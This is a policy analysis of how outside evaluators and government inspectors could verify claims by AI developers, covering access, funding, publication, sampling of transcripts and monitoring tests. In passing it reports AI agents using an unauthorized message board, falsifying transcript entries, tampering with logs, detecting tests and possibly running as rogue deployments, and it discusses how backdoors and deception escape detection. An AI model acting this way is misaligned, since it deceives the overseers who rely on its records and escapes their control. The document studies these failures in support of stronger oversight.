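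Public bodies are better suited to run tests that involve classified information or need a high level of independence from the companies. For example, a government laboratory could test whether a model helps design a nuclear weapon, while private evaluators check whether staff review monitoring alerts. A government that did all the evaluations itself would pay more and might leave private evaluators with too little work to develop their skills.

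In September the White House preferred to let the industry police itself. "These people are not 12-year-olds," one official told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing their own standards body before Amodei's essay. Such a body could agree on common tests quickly. But if the companies controlled it, they could weaken any standard they were about to fail, which is why the government's final say in the Brundage plan matters. Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Some people who heard the idea thought it unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely.

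### The evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition whose members include METR and AVERI, responded to the September promises with a letter listing conditions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that evaluators want the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors. They also want access to the board, freedom to publish their results and protection from retaliation, and they want each company to admit several evaluators with different specialties and perspectives. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the letter.

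The forum's members would benefit from these terms, but most of the terms address failures that have already happened elsewhere. At Davis-Besse, for example, both resident inspectors had seen a report that headquarters never heard about. Having inspectors report directly to senior officials might have prevented that.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture seems to fail the forum's condition that an evaluator have no other significant business with the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Four weeks later, Anthropic published its own criteria, under which evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. A consulting firm whose programmers rely on Claude would seem to depend on Anthropic.

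Anthropic is also paying for Accenture's work. It said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but neither existed yet. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. Gujarat's reformers also paid auditors from a central pool, but they assigned the auditors at random and checked their work. If each developer could choose its own evaluator, a common fund would remove only part of the evaluators' incentive to be lenient.

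### The dispute over publication

The companies' promises of editorial freedom did not settle what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Both still wanted strict control as of October 5, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

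The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Firms new to the work must let Anthropic check and approve what they write until they understand its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said it usually cuts confidential passages and lets evaluators mention any large cuts.

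Anthropic can reasonably want to check a new firm's facts, but it could do that by commenting on a draft, without a right to approve it. A right to approve is also most dangerous with a new firm, which has no reputation to lose and may badly want a second contract.

Even an evaluator whom nobody can veto may publish little. Reuters' sources said that the information that companies consider most valuable can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November report.

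### Goodwill and a small social circle

In September SE Gyges published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Critics of the arrangement complain that evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill and belong to the same social circle as the people they evaluate.

Curi gives examples of the second. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee left to work at METR. Some critics also point to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials add that the AI research community has always been small and that people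 who have built frontier models are well suited to evaluating them.

These ties are a reason to disclose interests and bring in a second evaluator without such ties, but they are weak evidence that anyone has softened a finding. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* similarly argues that critics should look at particular decisions rather than at who knows whom. The commenter is much more worried that evaluators might keep quiet for fear of losing access.

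The investigators at OpenAI conceded that this fear is real, although METR has also criticized Anthropic in public. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' efforts were good but rested "only" on their goodwill and were not sufficient.

### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how anyone can ensure that promised access produces useful results. A company could give an evaluator a desk, a badge and a thousand documents without letting them learn whether its models are safe. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also reports many questions about the state of the science behind evaluators' methods. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations ignore how often models create software vulnerabilities and how much their answers vary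 with the wording of a prompt.

The best reply is to start with a question that the access could settle. Alexander Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, suggests asking whether a model ever actively tried to undermine its own alignment training. In Meinke's view, a company should be able to answer with a clear no, but recent incidents show that companies will not, by default, both check this carefully and report it truthfully. According to Сизов, Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says an evaluator could, for example, compare checkpoints to find out when a worrying behavior appeared, examine the training tasks that might have rewarded it, and read the transcripts to see whether the company described the model's behavior accurately.

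This would be much better evidence than an interview with the head of safety, but it would not show whether the transcripts were complete or how often the search missed sabotage. Charnock and colleagues ask evaluators to publish their limitations and uncertainties, and these two should be among the first they report.

### Trade secrets

Developers worry that an embedded evaluator will learn something valuable and take it to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues accept that the risk is greater than with remote testing, because people working in an office see things by accident. They suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take out of the building, and making them wait before joining a competitor.

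Evaluators can take precautions of their own. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's output, and colleagues refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda" even when they both know which model it is. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers hired to break into their systems. They also suggest using AI to summarize material that is too sensitive to share directly, though an evaluator would then have to trust the summary.

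Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Position* that effective evaluation requires privacy for both the developer and the evaluator, partly so that the developer can't see the test questions.

Some of the precautions the companies have discussed could do more harm than good. Reuters reports that one idea is to have employees watch embedded teams work. An engineer who knows something embarrassing is less likely to mention it with a colleague from management in the room, especially after OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact. Another idea is to bar evaluators placed at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would be a sensible protection if it applied only to individuals, but a rule covering whole organizations would have prevented METR from assessing four companies in early 2026 and would make the companies' practices harder to compare.

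### Too few qualified people

An evaluator needs to understand frontier models well enough to notice when a company's explanation is wrong, and most people with that knowledge already work for the companies. METR has six people at Anthropic. Placing teams as large as those that inspect big banks at six developers would take 90 to 120 people, or 15 to 20 times as many.

Accenture and Booz Allen could supply many more people, but their experience is mostly in helping clients use AI. That experience is more useful for finding faults in a product than for judging whether a model is hiding its goals during training. Brundage and colleagues want to expand the supply without lowering the standard, through consortia in which small groups combine their skills and an accreditation program with several grades. A specialist in weapons biology and a specialist in monitoring code could then work on the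 same audit without either needing to understand the whole company.

Evaluators also take up the time of the company's experts. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated liaison to reduce this burden. But a liaison who arranged every interview would know whom the evaluators had spoken to.

### The cost of going first

A company that voluntarily admits evaluators may look worse than one that does not. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an assessment can uncover improprieties that harm a developer's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. A court might also force an evaluator to hand over its findings. A competitor that refuses evaluators has fewer published faults, pays nothing for an assessment, and doesn't need its engineers to sit for interviews.

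Suppose two developers each have ten serious weaknesses in their monitoring. One lets in an evaluator who finds six and publishes them, and the developer fixes all six. The public now knows of six past faults at the safer company and none at the other. Journalists and customers could easily conclude that the other company is safer, and so could a regulator that sends inspectors wherever it has heard of problems.

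Openness also benefits the company, which learns about its weaknesses before they cause an incident and may win the trust of customers or investors. These benefits were evidently enough for Anthropic and OpenAI in September, when the public was alarmed about AI, but may not be when the public is less alarmed or for a developer with more to hide.

### What a government inspector would change

An inspector with a legal right of entry would not need the company's goodwill. The law would apply to every large developer in the country, so none would be put at a disadvantage by opening up before the others, though developers abroad could still refuse inspection. Taxes or compulsory fees would fund the inspector, who therefore could not lose a client by writing a critical report.

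Inspectors need a legal right of access, which being part of a government does not automatically give them. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body, but it tests models by agreement with their developers. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the two companies would not give the institute access to new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but an inspector that depends on a developer's consent is in much the same position as METR.

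A government inspector would probably come from the same social circle, since there are few other people to hire. Inspectors who spend months in a company's building can also come to see things as the company does, as some bank examiners did. The government adds its own pressures, such as the informal contacts PBS News reported between the White House and the American testing center. Private evaluators are less exposed to that kind of interference.

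Trade secrets would be somewhat safer with officials who face penalties for leaking them, but a government might want to use what it learned for military or intelligence work. Staffing would probably get harder, because few governments can match what AI companies pay. Even with unlimited access, an official without a good test for deception would be no better at detecting it than METR.

The public might learn less from government inspectors than from private evaluators. Bank supervisors have broad access to banks' internal records but publish very little, and most of what they found at Silicon Valley Bank became public only after the bank failed. METR, a private evaluator, sees less than a bank supervisor would, but it has publicly reported that one of Anthropic's reports understated how fast AI was accelerating research. A law that brought in government inspectors should therefore require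 them to publish their main findings, or guarantee access for private evaluators who can publish theirs.

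## What the cases share, and which claims about AI training can be checked

A law that put inspectors inside AI companies would have to settle who pays them, whether they can arrive unannounced, what they can measure themselves, whether employees can speak freely, and what happens when they find a problem. Inspectors of factories, aircraft, reactors, banks and weapons programs have worked under very different arrangements.

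### Five conditions

| Case | Who chose and paid the inspector | Surprise visits | Measurement outside the inspected party's control | Staff free to speak | Findings forced action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California workplaces | the state | random selection | compensation claims | not studied | yes, through fines |
| Gujarat, old audits | the plant | no | none | not studied | mainly at the dirtiest plants |
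| Gujarat, reformed audits | random assignment, central pool | back-checks only | back-checks | not studied | mainly at the dirtiest plants |
| Boeing 737 MAX | the FAA, relying on Boeing's staff | unclear | none for MCAS before the crashes | signs of pressure | fines, small for Boeing |
| Davis-Besse | the government | yes | little, since the company supplied key records | some spoke openly, others made false statements | no, managers dropped the shutdown order |
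| Silicon Valley Bank | the government | constant supervision | market prices of its bonds | supervisors could question them | too slowly |
| Volkswagen, laboratory tests | regulators and the company | no, fixed schedule | defeated by the software | company concealed the truth | no |
| Volkswagen, road tests | a research group | yes | portable instruments | not asked | yes, once regulators took over |
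| Iraq before 1991 | governments, through the IAEA | no | declared material only | unlikely | found nothing to act on |
| Iraq after 1991 | the UN | yes | photographs and samples | rarely | yes, under threat of sanctions |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | invited, unpaid | no | scores of released models | about 15 interviews | no power to |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | invited, unpaid | no | Hugging Face's own logs | nine researchers | no power to |

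Outside measurement has the best record. Gujarat's false readings, Volkswagen's excess emissions and Iraq's magnets came to light when someone measured or photographed something the inspected party could not alter. But measurement helps only if someone acts on it. Anyone with a list of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds could have estimated their losses from market prices, and the bank still failed with 31 open findings.

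The cases conflict on how much it matters who pays the inspectors. In Gujarat, a package of reforms that changed who chose and paid the auditors cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. At Davis-Besse, the government paid the inspectors, and they still missed the corrosion. Payment probably affects whether inspectors report what they know, but doesn't help an inspector who sees rust-colored acid on a reactor recognize the danger.

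The cases also conflict on whether surprise inspections help. Danish hospitals did hardly any worse when inspectors came early, but an unannounced visit in Iraq let inspectors photograph a convoy of equipment as it left. Surprise seems to help when the evidence is easy to move and someone has a reason to move it. It would not have helped in the laboratory test of Volkswagen's cars, because the cars detected the test whenever it took place. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested.

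Talking to staff has had mixed results. Anthropic's answers to METR revealed flaws that its report had left out. But every Boeing worker investigators interviewed said they didn't know who had closed the door plug, and text messages and badge logs were more useful.

METR and Redwood could not punish OpenAI, but the prospect of bad publicity seems to have got them more data. That prospect is much less likely to stop a profitable training run. In Gujarat, pollution fell mostly at the plants that had reason to fear closure.

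Counting rows in the table is a poor way to rank the conditions, because most of these cases are famous for going wrong and several conditions often changed at once.

Anthropic's newest terms for METR do fairly well on two of the five. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The terms for METR's pre-release tests are weaker. METR (2026) drafted the summary of its work on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the result.

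### Seven claims and how to check them

Even an inspector with ideal working conditions can check some claims about AI development much better than others.

| Claim | Record needed | Check | How it can mislead | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training run used a stated amount of computing | chip counts, hours, utilization, power logs | compare with bills or meters the developer does not control | understated utilization, hidden chips | bills exist for rented chips; power checks tested in simulations and on one chip |
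| Data and reward signals were as described | dated datasets, training and grading code, checkpoints, logged steps | replay random steps | forged logs, or accurate logs of a badly designed reward | done on small models; proposed for frontier models |
| Internal evaluations were run and reported as described | questions, settings, transcripts, every score | rerun a random share on the saved checkpoint | unreported tests | evaluators have reviewed methods and scores; random reruns only proposed |
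| Testers tried hard enough to draw out abilities | prompts, tools, budgets, abandoned attempts | have a second team try to beat the result | both teams miss the same approach, or the model holds back | done in part, often in two weeks or less |
| Safeguards work in live systems | alerts, responses, permissions | plant attacks and count how many raise an alert | real attacks differ from planted ones, or the system changes | done by invitation at Anthropic and OpenAI |
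| Nothing was omitted | a separate log or independent total | match random entries between the two | both records have the same gap | done for one message board; full accounting of computing only proposed |
| The model is safe | all of the above, plus evidence about untested situations | no known check would settle it | the model passes only in situations like the tests | not possible |

### Data and reward signals

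An inspector can check how much computing a training run used without knowing what the model learned. Checking the training data takes more detailed records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer should record about a run, including the versions of the data and code, the main settings, the type of chip, and the start and end times. The developer signs the record and ties it to a digital fingerprint of the finished model. An inspector can then confirm that the record refers to the model in use, although the developer could still have signed a false record.

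An inspector can check whether the record is true by repeating part of the training. *SciCheck* (2026) describes Proof-of-Learning, a method in which the developer saves checkpoints and logs the data used between them. The inspector picks some of the intervals, trains from one checkpoint to the next and compares the result with the developer's. Researchers have since found ways to forge a log that passes this check for less than the cost of honest training.

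Two computers can also get slightly different results from the same training run even when no one has cheated. Computers round their sums, so the order in which they add numbers matters. A machine that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,010. *OVIG* (2026) explains that different chips can add in different orders. An inspector who replays training on other hardware may therefore have to accept small discrepancies, which could let some cheating go undetected.

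*OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, removes these discrepancies by fixing the order of the operations. Gensyn published the model's data, code and every checkpoint, so anyone can replay any step of its training on a single piece of ordinary hardware and get exactly the same numbers. A frontier developer would not publish all that, but it could let an inspector replay steps on its premises if it had trained the model with a fixed order of operations from the start.

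*Training Witnesses* needs less replaying. It records a compact fingerprint of the model after every update and replays only a random sample of updates. On a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. An inspector with access to both the model and its training data can use the record to tell whether the developer used a particular document and whether it left out one it claims to have excluded. The practical version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a small hidden program that signs the log, although many employees at a frontier developer would have the skills to try.

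Replay requires the developer to reveal a lot. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), which covers models that a contractor fine-tunes for a client, the auditor sees the checkpoints and data needed to repeat each chosen interval. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could instead prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data. However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving a training run as substantially harder than proving that a model produced a particular output. *Training Witnesses* cites a system that takes a little under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving one update of a trillion-parameter model would take about a day, and a training run has many thousands of updates.

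Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model's own attempts become training data. The log would have to include those attempts and their scores. Even an exact replay would confirm only that the grader ran as recorded. To find out whether the grader rewarded cheating, someone has to read its code and a sample of high-scoring attempts.

### Internal evaluations

In their January 2026 paper on access, Charnock and colleagues count a yes-or-no statement as the least a developer can disclose about its internal evaluations. For example, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. At the next level, the company explains its methods, sample sizes and margins of error. At the highest, it hands over full reports and transcripts from its attempts to break the model's safeguards. A yes-or-no statement is weak evidence, but it is definite enough to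 embarrass the company if it proves false.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Rerunning a random sample of the benchmarks would check the reported scores with little effort. If ten of the 212 scores were wrong, a sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 40 would have an 88% chance. Reruns would not reveal benchmarks that Anthropic had left out.

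Common reporting rules would make omissions easier to notice. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations were rigorous. The standard currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons.

### Whether testers tried hard enough

An inspector can judge how much a low score means by asking which tools the testers gave the model, how much computing power they allowed it and which approaches they abandoned. But the best check is to have a second team try to beat the score with more time, more computing power and a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests. If the second team scores much higher, the original test was too weak. A similar score makes the original result more convincing, although both teams may have missed the same approach.

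The second team should include more than copies of the first team's software. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that the background information given to an automated auditor can affect what it draws out of a model. Two automated audits with the same instructions could therefore miss the same thing.

In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days, half the time the EU's code of practice recommends for most evaluations. METR wrote that it was gathering evidence about the model's research abilities and was not trying to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. It also did not assess the model's alignment. A regulator would therefore be wrong to count this evaluation as an outside check on Anthropic's thresholds.

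### How much access an audit needs

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels. They think a minor update might require only querying the model and receiving minimal information about it. A model with a big jump in abilities might call for a partial view of its internals and substantial information. Full access might suit a model far more capable than earlier ones, or one whose release depends on the evaluation.

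Charnock and colleagues do not think one kind of access can replace another. For example, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave) may be very hard to find by asking the model questions, even if the evaluator has the whole training dataset. Tlaie and Farrell suggest searching for backdoors by measuring how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in its input or weights, which requires some access to its internals. An evaluator who tries to talk a model out of its safeguards only needs to be able to query it.

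Goyal and colleagues measured how far one resource can substitute for another. In their lie-detection experiment, an auditor's score is the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so an auditor that guesses would score 50% on average.

| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 73% | 90% |
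| One internal layer | 92% | 98% |

Thirty times as many transcripts made up for most but not quite all of the missing access. An auditor that saw only the text of the replies scored 78% on a Mistral model but 91% on Google's Gemma, so a rule based on the Gemma result would give an auditor of the Mistral model too little access.

In the task with swapped answers, auditors who saw only the answers did no better than guessing, however many they collected. So Charnock and colleagues are right about some audits, while developers and regulators can negotiate over access in others. Regulators would do better to choose the claim they want to check and request the access it requires than to set one level of access for every audit.

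Even with full access, auditors were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, and this limit matters more than any of these trade-offs. With all the transcripts and every internal layer the experiment offered, they scored 99% on the kind of lie they had trained on but averaged 67% on new kinds. For some new kinds, extra access made them worse. An evaluator who reported only the 99% would describe the test accurately but greatly overstate how well the auditor detects deception.

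### How many runs an inspector has to read

Some claims are about how often something happens, such as a claim that agents do not tamper with their logs. An inspector can test them by reading random records. If a fraction *f* of runs shows a behavior, the chance that a random run does not show it is 1 − *f*. The probability that *n* random runs include at least one example is therefore

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

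If one run in 1,000 shows the behavior, an inspector who reads 3,000 runs has about a 95% chance of finding it. If one in 10,000 does, reading 1,300 runs gives about a 12% chance, and the inspector would need to read about 30,000 to reach 95%.

Reading a random sample of runs works very well for finding common problems. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July 2026, and about 1,200 of them used the unauthorized message board. If there were 50,000 agents, someone who read 100 random runs would have had a 91% chance of seeing at least one that used the board.

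Reading transcripts at random is very unlikely to find rare problems. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four serious incidents. If each incident took up a single transcript, a random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including any of them. Inspectors therefore need a filter to find suspicious transcripts, and they need to know how many it misses.

A random sample can also miss many cases of misbehavior. If an inspector reads 3,000 random runs and finds no tampering, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. If the company's agents complete a million runs a week, there could still be nearly 1,000 cases of tampering among them.

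The formula assumes that the inspector chooses runs at random, the records are honest, and whoever reads them recognizes the behavior. All three assumptions were problematic in the investigation at OpenAI.

OpenAI chose most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts by searching for the name of the message board. This was sensible for studying the board, but nobody could use those transcripts to estimate how many of the company's other agents misbehaved. To get a random sample, an inspector needs a full list of runs and must choose from it in a way the developer can't predict. The list should cover every team, since 3,000 runs from one research group provide little evidence about the others.

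Agents made false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts. This makes sampling less reliable, because the agents with something to hide have the most reason to alter their records. If half of the runs with a behavior show no trace of it, each run an inspector samples is half as likely to reveal it.

Readers also miss some cases. If a reader recognizes the behavior with probability *r*, then *fr* replaces *f* in the formula. For a behavior that occurs in one run in 1,000, a reader who checks 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of finding it at least once if they recognize every case, 78% if they recognize half, and 45% if they recognize a fifth.

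Wijk and colleagues found that the AI model they used to read transcripts had missed false entries made by the agent that started the message board. Their results also depended on definitions. They estimated that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts under a narrow definition, and around 50% under looser ones. These calculations also assume that a reader's mistakes are independent. A model that never recognizes a subtle form of deception will find no examples of it, even if it reads every transcript in the company.

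### Live safeguards

Claims about safeguards matter because agents inside AI companies may already be able to cause trouble. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

Evaluators have tested the monitoring of such agents by attacking it, but their findings can go out of date. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue that findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways to get around its safeguards. They expect findings about logging, access controls and monitoring to last longer, and findings about who makes decisions to last longest.

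Monitoring systems are worth inspecting thoroughly because the results should remain useful after the next model arrives, unless the company has also changed its agents' permissions. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks covered whether companies complied with their own safety frameworks. The 2026 attacks on monitoring begin to fill that gap.

### Omissions and the claim that a model is safe

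A regulator could set up in advance the kind of completeness test that METR and Redwood improvised at OpenAI. It could require developers to send a copy of certain logs to a separate system, then check whether a random sample of entries from each system also appears in the other. The test would still miss anything that neither system recorded.

The claim that a model is safe covers everything it might do, including in situations nobody has thought of and with tools that do not exist yet. Checking the other six claims would give a regulator good reasons to be more or less worried. For example, a regulator might establish that a developer reported its tests accurately, that two teams failed to make the model build a weapon, and that monitors caught 95 of 100 planted attacks. But such results may not extend to new cases, since the auditors that scored 99% on familiar lies scored 67% on new ones.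 A developer that wants outsiders to verify its claims should publish the narrower ones, with the conditions under which they hold.
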